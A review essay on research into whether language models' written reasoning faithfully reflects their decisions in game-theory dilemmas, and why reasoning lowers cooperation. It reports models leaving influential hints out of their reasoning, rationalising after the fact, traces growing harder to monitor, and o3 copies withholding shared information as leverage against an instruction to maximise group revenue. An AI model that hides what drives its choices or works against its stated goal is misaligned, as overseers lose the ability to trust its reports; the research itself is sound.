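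All 15 models stated this intention less often when the evidence came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them state it more often. A model that looks up its partner's record in a database might therefore disclose less about how it used that record than one that reads it in the prompt.

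### Inserting an error

Unlike a hint test, which changes the prompt, an error-insertion test changes the model's reasoning. Lanham and colleagues took a finished chain of thought, had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and deleted everything after it. The original model then continued from the mistake and gave a final answer. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the written reasoning.

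In one algebra problem, 30 per cent of a population owned a television, and 24 per cent of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, it calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67.

When a mistake was inserted into the model's reasoning, the answer changed for about 52 per cent of algebra problems, 21 per cent of a broad set of exam questions and 7 per cent of easy science questions, averaged over the positions where the mistake could go. Some of these answers would have changed even without the mistake, because the model generated the rest of its reasoning again. In other cases the model may have corrected the mistake, which would leave the answer unchanged even though the model was using its earlier reasoning.

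Lanham and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps only because the extra text gives the model more room to compute, or because its wording carries hidden information. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy over answering directly, and rewording it made little difference. The benefit of reasoning in this 2023 model therefore seemed to come from what the text said. But they warn that reasoning can influence an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it, and that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still correctly describe why it chose that answer.

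In a dilemma, an experimenter could edit the model's written reasoning, changing "keeping earns 100 points more whatever my partner does" to "100 points less". A model that relies on this sentence should then give its points. If it keeps them without correcting the mistake, something other than the stated comparison probably determines its choice. If it switches, the sentence matters, but the written reasoning may still omit other influences, such as the order of the options.

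### Asking the question in reverse

Hints and inserted errors are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for inconsistent reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other.

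When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again. In one such answer, it argued that places on different continents can't be compared this way. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but the two are inconsistent.

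The researchers collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on that type of question.
- The less accurate answers went in the direction of that lean.

By this measure, 13.49 per cent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. These low rates are consistent with the results of hint tests, because they cover only one kind of hidden influence, a lean towards yes or no, and only where it was strong enough to produce contradictory answers.

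Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the names might instead change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might then lead to the answer. In that case the reasoning would be inconsistent but would still describe what produced each answer. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean towards an answer in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

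Ong ran a similar test on a dilemma by swapping the prison sentences while keeping the names of the options. In the swapped version, the option called "cooperate" was dominant, but both players did better if both chose "defect". GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo had always cooperated when the prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma. After the swap, they still chose "cooperate" in every run, with and without reasoning.

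In examples from the swapped version, both models wrote that they would follow tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating. This reasoning is poor because "cooperate" was no longer the friendly move. But it may be faithful, since the models seem to have recognised a famous game and copied a famous strategy, as they described in their traces.

A version that left out the name of the game but kept the words "cooperate" and "defect" gave a different result. Swapping the payoffs raised GPT-4o's choice of "defect" from 0 to 70 per cent when it answered directly, but only from 0 to 35 per cent when it reasoned. With only 20 runs per condition, the difference may be partly due to chance.

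One of GPT-4o's traces from this version misstated a payoff. It gave prison sentences of three years each if both players cooperated, one year each if both defected, none for a lone defector and five years for a lone cooperator. Ong concludes that this mistake led GPT-4o to cooperate. But on those figures, defecting gives a player a shorter sentence whatever the other does, and both players do better if both defect than if both cooperate. Something other than the stated payoffs must have produced the choice, most likely the word "cooperate" itself.

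### Evidence on the strongest models

Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests on the strongest commercial models, because the companies hide the models' raw traces. The companies' own reports are the main source of evidence, and Davies and Bearman reviewed those published up to mid-October 2026. None of the three leading developers reported a full set of faithfulness tests.

Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking and still finds some in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's results suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not regularly report on faithfulness, but it described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though still readable and informative.

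OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra could complete many more tasks without a chain of thought and had much more control over what it wrote in one. A model depends less on its trace if it can solve a dilemma without writing, and it can more easily leave things out if it can control what it writes. These abilities don't show that the model does leave things out, but acknowledgement rates from open-weight models may not apply to a model like this.

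### From reasoning to action in poker

A model's choice may not match its reasoning trace, either because the model announces one action and takes another or because the action it announces doesn't follow from its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two mismatches separately in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker.

To check the reasoning, Wang had models write down two numbers and a rule before each decision. The numbers were the hand's equity, which is the share of the pot it could expect to win, and the pot odds, which are the cost of calling (matching the current bet) as a share of the pot after the call. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

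| Model | Took a different action from the one announced | Announced an action that broke the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% of decisions | 11.3% of decisions |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | Not tested |

The low rates in the middle column depend on the model announcing its action on a separate, labelled line. When Wang used software to find the announced action in ordinary prose, the mismatch appeared to be 26.4 per cent for Claude and 22.0 per cent for Gemini. Models often mention several actions while deciding, and the software picked the wrong one. A study of cooperation that searches traces for phrases like "I should cooperate" could produce the same kind of false mismatch.

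Mismatches between words and actions are rare in simpler games too. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) found them in 29 of 12,600 traces from coordination games, or 0.2 per cent. In one, a DeepSeek model wrote that hunting stag was the safest choice and then chose to hunt hare. But low rates like this are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that chose an option for its position in the list would normally still name that option before taking it.

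The mismatches between reasoning and conclusion are more informative, but they don't necessarily show unfaithful reasoning either. In one example, Claude estimated an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. Under the rule it should have raised, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents. Claude gave this reason openly, and caution may well have been the real cause. When Wang told Claude to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent.

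Wang puts more weight on the direction of the errors. When Claude broke the rule, it chose the more cautious action 99.5 per cent of the time. The rule itself may explain much of this, because whenever it calls for a raise, any other action is more cautious. If there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero, so the rule calls for a raise with almost any hand.

The equivalent in a dilemma would be a model that calculates that keeping its points earns 100 more, then gives them away to build trust. A researcher who scored only the arithmetic would call the conclusion invalid, although the trace might describe exactly why the model gave the points away.

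### Rationales in prisoner's dilemma tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) argue that models' written reasons produce their choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI and Google, and in one tournament Anthropic, played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The chance that a game ended after each round was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the tournament. The models wrote almost 32,000 short rationales, one before each move.

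Payne and Alloui-Cros make three main arguments:

- The model writes the rationale before the move in a single piece of text, so the rationale constrains the move.
- What the rationale discusses is closely related to the move, which they would not expect if the model were just justifying a choice it had already made.
- Mistakes in a rationale sometimes lead to unusual moves.

The rationale comes before the move, so it could have influenced the move, but the order doesn't prove that it did. In the easy science questions that Lanham and colleagues tested, the reasoning also came before the answer but rarely changed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason in a hidden trace before it replies. If it did so in these tournaments, it may have chosen its move before it wrote the visible rationale.

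The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2 per cent of the time when their rationale discussed the opponent's strategy, and never when it didn't, but only about 23 rationales didn't discuss it. A model that had already decided to retaliate would also naturally cite the opponent's defection to justify this, so rationalisation after the fact would produce the same correlation.

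The history of the game can also affect the rationale and the move. The table shows how often Google's Gemini models cooperated, depending on whether their rationales mentioned how long the game might last. The number of rationales is in brackets.

| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperated, length mentioned | Cooperated, length not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.2% (696) | 85.3% (381) |
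| 10%, with a random player added in every phase | 93.4% (213) | 13.6% (22) |
| 25% | 62.5% (120) | 81.6% (98) |
| 75% | 0.7% (146) | 0.0% (2) |

In one tournament, the model cooperated 2 points more often when its rationale mentioned the length of the game. In another, where games had the same chance of ending, the difference was 80 points. Thinking about the future is unlikely to have such different effects in two similar tournaments. The 22 rationales that didn't mention the game's length may come mostly from games in which the opponent kept defecting, which would give the model both a reason to defect and something more pressing to write about.

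The best evidence for Payne and Alloui-Cros's view that the stated reasoning drives the choice comes from a miscalculation by Gemini. In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, a game lasts 1/0.75 = 1.33 rounds on average. In one rationale, Gemini calculated the average as four rounds and concluded that cooperation would be worthwhile over that time. It then cooperated, which it did in only 2.2 per cent of its moves in that tournament.

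Cooperating is consistent with the mistake. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a grim trigger player scores at least as well as defecting when the chance of another round is at least one half. The true chance was 25 per cent, but an average of four rounds implies 75 per cent. This is a single case, though, and the model may have already leaned towards cooperating and accepted the figure because it supported that choice. An error-insertion test could settle this by putting "four rounds" into rationales that led to defection, putting the correct figure into this one, and checking whether the moves change.

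OpenAI's model cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves in the same tournament. One of its rationales cited the 75 per cent chance that the game would end, then concluded that cooperating could build trust for later rounds. A high chance of ending favours defection, so that fact probably had little influence on the move. Because the models wrote a rationale for every move, the tournaments also can't show how they would have played without one.

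### What a second model can find in a trace

Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models label a tenth of the rationales. The two agreed on 84.0 per cent of labels for the length of the game and 86.6 per cent for whether the player had modelled its opponent. Many of the disagreements arose because one model counted only an explicit guess at the opponent's strategy, such as tit-for-tat, as modelling, while the other counted any reference to the opponent's past moves.

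These labels can show which considerations a model writes about and how that changes between conditions, but not whether those considerations produced the move. The same is true of the counts of justifications in the experiments with similarity scores. In several comparisons, Payne and Alloui-Cros used only labels on which both labelling models agreed, which removes ambiguous cases and may make a correlation look stronger. The decision may also influence the labels, because many rationales end with it.

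*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) dealt with that problem by removing every mention of a move from models' explanations of chess puzzles, then asking models to work out which move each explanation supported. When GPT-4.1 mini read its own explanations, it recovered the move it had chosen in 38 to 40 per cent of cases and the correct move in 6 to 9 per cent. Two other models recovered the chosen move in only 6 to 10 per cent. In a smaller test, these two did only slightly better with an explanation than with the board alone. How much information a trace seems to contain therefore depends heavily on which model reads it.

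Parfenova also gave a model explanations from other puzzles. When these were brief, the share of puzzles in which the correct move was among the model's top three fell from 42 to 26 per cent. Irrelevant but plausible text can therefore influence a choice. If replacing a reasoning trace changes a model's move in a dilemma, the text affects the move, but the original trace may still not have given the real reason.

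In a more demanding test, a second model predicts what the first will do when the situation changes. If the first model's explanation is faithful, it should help with that prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations do help, in tests across seven subject areas. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the explanations of two Qwen models, even when the second model was as strong as Claude Opus 4.8. It suggests that the results differ because of the tasks, since the positive results came from decisions about structured data and its own tests used unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations.

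A prisoner's dilemma is closer to structured data, so the method might work well there. An observer could read a trace from a game with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, then predict the model's choice when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 300 to 210. A model that follows the dominance argument should still defect, but one that cares how much it gains by defecting might start to cooperate. If traces don't help observers tell these models apart, the reasons in them probably aren't the ones that determine the choice.

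### A hint test for a dominance dilemma

In a hint test for a dilemma, each prompt would instruct the model to maximise its own points in a single round against a partner who chooses independently. The options would have neutral names, and their order would vary between prompts. Half the prompts would add a hint in favour of the cooperative option, such as a claim that the model chose it in an earlier conversation.

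A dominance dilemma has an advantage over exam questions for testing how a model responds to hints. Following a professor's opinion on a hard science question can be sensible, because the opinion is some evidence about the answer. In the dilemma, keeping earns more whatever anyone recommends, and even reliable news about the partner's choice gives no reason to switch. The prompt should make clear that the partner doesn't see the hint, because otherwise the hint could link the two players' choices.

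Models don't always make the same choice when given the same prompt, so the experimenter needs many answers to each one. Suppose a model cooperates in 20 of 100 answers without the hint and 60 of 100 with it. At least 40 of the 60 cooperative answers are then due to the hint, give or take about 12 for sampling error. If the model reports relying on the hint in only 15 of the 60 traces, at least 25 traces omit a cause of the choice. The experimenter doesn't need to know which individual answers the hint changed.

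Some hints would be easier for a model to report than others. Ye and colleagues changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points by presenting its persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. A trace that didn't mention the list would omit a major cause of the model's choices, but the model may have had no way to detect the list's effect. A claim about an earlier conversation is a better test of whether a model omits something it has detected.

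The hardest part may be finding a hint that changes the models' choices. Recent models told to maximise their points defect almost every time, and if a hint doesn't change that, they have no influence to acknowledge. Similarity scores from dice and coins are promising hints to try first, because they led several models to cooperate in experiments by Kundu and colleagues. Researchers could count how many of the cooperative traces openly rely on a random number.

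*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) may be the closest work. In its simulation, a model completes tasks to earn credits and pays 10 credits per round to keep running. In one scenario, it starts with 9 credits and chooses how to divide the work between itself and another model, which never learns about the choice. Perrault and Wilder vary the rewards and what the first model knows about the other, then infer the first model's motives from how its choices change.

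The researchers rely on choices because they consider chains of thought a rich but sometimes unreliable source. They find that different models cooperate for substantially different reasons. But only one player makes a choice in this scenario, so it is not a dominance dilemma. A hint test also needs a cue that gives the model no good reason to change its choice, and facts about the other model can be good reasons to help it.

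## Why reasoning moves models toward defection

Researchers have proposed, or their results suggest, four explanations for why reasoning can lower cooperation. Each has its own prediction, and none covers every case.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training on human feedback gives a model a cooperative first response, which it drops once it writes out the payoffs | Cooperation in direct answers rises after training on human feedback |
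| Training on problems with a single correct answer teaches a model to treat a dilemma as a sum to solve | Cooperation falls after training on mathematics or code |
| Writing leads a model to recognise a textbook game and recite its standard solution | The model gives the standard solution even when someone has changed the payoffs |
| Reasoning models adopt a bargaining stance and hold back help in order to trade it | The model withholds help even when helping is free |

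More than one may be true, and different models may defect for different reasons.

### Cooperation before and after human feedback

Li and Shirado suggest an explanation based on human feedback. A model first learns from text that contains every kind of response to a dilemma. Developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers, which Li and Shirado think favours cooperative answers. They compare this to children learning norms of cooperation as they grow up. If so, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, should cooperate less than the same model after training on human feedback.

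Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-8B shifts towards cooperation in its later layers, and that training on feedback did not create this shift. They used the logit lens, which converts the activity after each layer into probabilities for the next word. Through about the first three quarters of the layers, "Defect" was more probable. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 before falling to 0.39 in the last layer. The late rise also appears in the base model, and instruction tuning only modifies it. Setting one component of the internal activity to different values moved the probability of cooperating between 0 and 0.93, so this kind of activity can control the choice.

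The late rise disappeared when the options were called "Circle" and "Square", so the model may have learned from ordinary text that cooperating is good. That can't fully explain cooperation in other models. Li and Shirado's prompts contain neither "cooperate" nor "defect", and GPT-4o still gave its points away in 95 of 100 direct answers, although the word "give" may have a similar effect.

The other half of the explanation, that writing overrides the first response, is better supported. Before Llama-3-70B had written any reasoning, its probability of cooperating was 0.82, as measured by the lens. In games where it reasoned step by step, it scored 0.00 on the researchers' scale, meaning that both players almost always defected. Their discussion calls this score full cooperation, but that contradicts their definition. The comparison is rough because the lens readings came from prompts without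 the usual chat formatting.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open-weight models at three stages of training: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after a further stage that rewarded preferred or correct answers. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of a public goods game and saw up to 40 past rounds. The table gives average contribution rates in per cent.

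| Family | Base | After example answers | After the further stage | What the further stage rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 38 | 36 | Preferred answers |
| Llama / Tülu 3 | 98 | 38 | 30 | Preferred answers |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48 | 54 | 89 | Preferred answers |
| InternLM2 | 37 | 39 | 46 | Preferred answers |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron | 16 | 53 | 41 | Preferred answers |
| OLMo 3 | 10 | 7 | 13 | Preferred answers |
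| DeepSeekMath | 99 | 36 | 4 | Correct mathematics |

Average contributions fell from 58 to 38 per cent after training on example answers, then hardly changed after training on preferences. Preference training raised contributions in three model families and lowered them in three. Only Zephyr showed the large rise that the human-feedback explanation predicts.

However, the base models' high cooperation rates are poor evidence of generosity. SmolLM2's base model contributed in almost every round at every payoff setting, but in the traveler's dilemma, where cooperating means claiming a large amount, it claimed close to the minimum. A model that picks the first option listed could produce both results, if the cooperative option and the lowest claim came first.

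One-shot games give the human-feedback explanation a little more support. In the public goods game, models contributed 8.6 percentage points more after the further training stage than before it. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 1.7 points less, but this difference was much smaller than the variation between model families. However, every model wrote a rationale before choosing, and the explanation is about answers given without one. Training could have made the models' first responses more cooperative, and writing a rationale could then have removed that effect from the results.

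### Training on problems with one right answer

Developers train reasoning models largely on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. This training may lead a model to treat any question that contains numbers as having one right answer, and in a dilemma the dominance argument gives defection as that answer.

Li and Shirado also suggest that reasoning models may have inherited a zero-sum "mindset" from poker algorithms. They trace reasoning techniques back to algorithms that beat professional poker players. Poker is zero-sum because one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is loose, since researchers developed chain-of-thought prompting on arithmetic and common-sense questions.

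The paper's own punishment results also count against the idea that reasoning makes models try to beat their partner. In second-party punishment, a player with that goal should always punish, because paying 6 points to take 30 from the partner improves the player's relative score by 24. Yet all five models punished less with reasoning, as would a player who cared only about its own total.

The last training stage of the DeepSeekMath family was reinforcement learning on mathematics, which makes the family a direct test of single-answer training. Contributions fell from 36 to 4 per cent at that stage, the largest fall of any family, and cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fell from about 9 to 4 per cent.

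The result does not recur in a second model family, Nemotron, which Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages. The table gives average cooperation in five games, three of which are dominance dilemmas.

| Latest training stage | One-shot games | Repeated games, 40 past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 46% |
| Example answers | 40% | 45% |
| Human preferences | 56% | 39% |
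| Following instructions | 67% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 54% |
| Programming | 61% | 53% |
| Repairing software | 62% | 52% |

The mathematics stage changed cooperation by about a point in either setting, and programming lowered it by 4 points in one-shot games. Training on the example answers lowered one-shot cooperation the most, by 16 points. Those answers already included worked reasoning and code, so Nemotron could have learned to calculate from them, leaving little to learn from the mathematics stage.

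Training on human preferences then raised one-shot cooperation by 16 points, as the human-feedback explanation predicts. But this only returned it to its starting level, and cooperation in repeated games fell. None of the four explanations predicts the 11-point rise from training the model to follow instructions.

Reasoning can also lead models to defect without special training in reasoning. Asking GPT-4o to write out fifteen steps in the public goods game lowered its cooperation most of the way to o1's level. But GPT-4o's ordinary training almost certainly included a lot of mathematics, so this result doesn't fully rule out training on single-answer problems as a cause.

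*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the study in which models could join a group with punishments and rewards, tested o3-mini at three effort levels. The model's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens out of 20 at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. If reasoning models defect because they calculate, more effort might be expected to lower contributions instead. But the high-effort figure comes from a single run, in which contributions swung between extremes. Punishment can also make contributing profitable, so a model that calculated better might have contributed more for selfish reasons.

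### Reciting the solution to a familiar game

Any large model's training data includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. The textbook answer to the one-shot game is to defect, but the most famous strategy for the repeated game, tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation. A model that recognises the game and repeats an answer from that data could therefore move toward either defection or cooperation.

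In the best available test, Ong swapped the payoffs so that "defect" became the cooperative option. A model that followed the payoffs would change its choice. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose "defect" (Y in the neutral version) on its first move before and after the swap.

| Wording of the prompt | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Names the iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
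| Leaves out the name but keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% → 70% | 0% → 35% |
| Neutral, with options X and Y | 25% → 70% | 5% → 100% |

In the middle row, where the prompt still mentions prisoners and sentences, GPT-4o responded to the new payoffs half as often when it reasoned as when it answered directly. Reasoning made it follow the familiar game more than the new payoffs. Ong found that GPT-4o had identified the game in its reasoning.

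With neutral wording, reasoning had the opposite effect, and GPT-4o adapted to the swap every time it reasoned. The evidence for this reversal is somewhat stronger than for the result with familiar wording (p = 0.02 versus 0.06, Fisher's exact test on the answers after the swap). Reasoning seems to help GPT-4o use the payoffs when the wording doesn't suggest a ready-made answer, and to get in the way when it does. Mistral-Nemo didn't show this pattern. It almost never changed its choice with familiar wording, and with neutral wording it adapted slightly less often after reasoning.

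The neutral row also includes a case where reasoning raised cooperation. With the original and swapped payoffs combined, GPT-4o took the cooperative option in 29 of 40 direct answers and 39 of 40 reasoned ones. Either reciting tit-for-tat or calculating the value of cooperation in later rounds would produce this result. In one trace GPT-4o identified Y as the cooperative choice, so replacing the words with letters had not hidden the structure of the game.

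The models' written justifications are consistent with recitation but don't establish it. In the game with sanctions, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these justifications into categories. o1-mini, the only model whose contributions declined, cited the Nash equilibrium 32 points more often than the models whose contributions grew. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its choice alone, and in a one-shot dominance dilemma it means that everyone defects. But this compares one reasoning model with several chat models, and a model that had worked out the answer itself might also use the textbook term for it.

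Ong tested only repeated games. In a one-shot version with swapped payoffs, "cooperate" would be the dominant option. If a model told to maximise its own points still chose "defect" after reasoning, it would be responding to the label rather than the payoffs.

### Bargaining when help is free

Dominance gives a player a reason to withhold help only if helping lowers the player's own payoff. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested models in a game where it didn't. They divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model and gave each copy two tasks at a time. Each task needed four pieces, most of which other copies held. Copies could ask for pieces and send pieces without losing them. A copy earned $10,000 for each completed task it submitted, and sending a piece neither cost nor earned it anything. The researchers instructed every copy to maximise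 the group's total revenue.

The best policy is to ask for everything needed, send everything requested and submit each task as soon as it is finished. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To distinguish unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated the requests in one condition and the replies in another. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

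| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

When software answered the requests, o3 did nearly as well as the program, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. It failed when copies of itself had to answer. Yadav and colleagues found explicit mentions of withholding or leverage in 39.3 per cent of o3's recorded thoughts, and none in those of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 copy described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip".

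A bonus of 1,000 dollars for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to about 100. This is consistent with o3 having withheld pieces to get something in return, but also with it having ignored the group's revenue and often not sent pieces because it had nothing to gain or lose by sending them. Only the language in the reasoning traces favours the bargaining explanation, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such thoughts may rationalise a choice.

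Some of the failure may come from confusion. One o3 copy planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders always keep their information. Without automation, copies of o3-mini sent about 95 pieces of information for every 100 requests. Automating the requests should only have helped, yet it cut the model's output by two thirds. The flood of automatic requests may have disrupted o3-mini in some way unrelated to its willingness to share.

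The study also can't show that reasoning caused the withholding, because it never compared the same model with and without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model too, and it shared almost everything. Whatever made o3 bargain must be more specific than thinking before answering, and could come from any part of OpenAI's training.

Players in a one-shot dilemma with simultaneous choices have nothing to bargain over, so a bargaining stance could affect their choices only as a habit carried over from other settings. It is a more natural explanation for repeated games, where Jung and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote more about risks such as exploitation and retaliation, while chat models used more cooperative wording. When the researchers introduced players they call resilient cooperators, the reasoning models' language shifted towards cooperation, so their bargaining stance,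 if that is what it is, depends a good deal on the partner. The chat models' language hardly changed.

### Fast and slow cooperation in people

The title of Li and Shirado's paper comes from a 2012 article by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. In a public goods game, people who decided faster contributed more. Since fast and slow deciders may differ in other ways, the researchers also told some people to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. The hurried group contributed more. Rand and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish.

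In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment. The hurried group contributed 0.4 percentage points less than the group that waited when everyone was counted, but about 10 points more when only people who obeyed the time limits were. The second comparison is unreliable because two thirds of the hurried group missed the deadline, and those who met it may have been more cooperative to begin with. The first is also hard to interpret because it includes so many people who weren't really hurried.

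Meta-analyses disagree too. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis covered 67 studies and found 17 per cent more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, though only in games where cooperating couldn't benefit the player later. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments and found a smaller effect, with no clear effect left when they excluded six experiments that urged people to rely on emotion. Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni reported in 2016 that extreme time pressure makes people more selfish. It is therefore uncertain whether humans show the pattern that models are supposed to share with them.

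If the effect exists in people, it is much weaker than in models. The largest estimates for people are between 10 and 20 per cent, while Qwen3-30B went from always cooperating to never cooperating. People also start out less cooperative. They cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to the meta-analyses that Affonso cites, compared with 95 per cent for GPT-4o.

Rand explains intuitive cooperation as a habit from daily life, where people mostly deal with the same partners repeatedly and benefit from cooperating. Deliberation lets them notice that a particular game is different. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people's cooperation fell from 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner to 28.5 per cent with changing ones, while a Phi model's rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

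Rand's theory would still have predicted one result quite well. According to the theory, reflection reduces people's cooperation only when cooperating isn't in their own interest. In the prisoner's dilemmas of *The Memory Curse*, reasoning likewise reduced cooperation when models saw no past rounds and made almost no difference when they saw at least one.

This makes the analogy a fair description of some models, but it doesn't establish the cause. Hurrying a person limits the time for thought. Having a model answer directly changes the text it has to work from, but the amount of computation for each token stays roughly the same. People also get their habit of cooperating from living among other people, whereas models get theirs from training text and from whatever their developers rewarded. The analogy doesn't explain which of those sources matters, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating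 when it reasoned. Li and Shirado point out that a model could have shown the reverse pattern, choosing greedily at first and generously after reasoning.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate the explanations, an experimenter would give the same one-shot dilemmas, with no stated goal, to versions of one model from every stage of its training. Each version would have to answer directly in half the trials and would reason through a chain of thought first in the other half. Some prompts would use familiar wording and others neutral wording, and each wording would appear with both the original and swapped payoffs.

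If human feedback creates the cooperative first response, direct answers should become more cooperative at the preference stage, and the gap between direct and reasoned answers should first appear there. If single-answer training is responsible, reasoned answers should become less cooperative at the mathematics stage. Recitation requires only the textbooks in the original training text, so it could appear as soon as a model can reason coherently. A model that recites should fail to follow swapped payoffs when the wording is familiar. Finding out when bargaining begins would require running the free-help task separately, with reasoning on and off.

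*Coopshift* is the closest experiment so far. It covers the training stages and the one-shot games, but every one-shot answer comes with a rationale. A separate test, in which the prompt supplied a history of play, includes some public goods decisions without a rationale. When the prompt announced a final round, models contributed in 73.7 per cent of these decisions, averaged over the three training stages. In another final-round test, which asked for a rationale first, the models fine-tuned on example answers contributed in 35.8 per cent of decisions when they saw past rounds and about 51.5 per cent when they didn't. Contribution rates were lower with a rationale, as expected, but the two tests used different payoffs and histories, and only the first included base models.

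The missing half of the experiment would cost little to run, because all the models in *Coopshift* are free to download and none has more than about 8 billion parameters. The results might not carry over to the strongest commercial models. Only the developers of those models could run the experiment on them, because they don't publish the versions from earlier stages of training.
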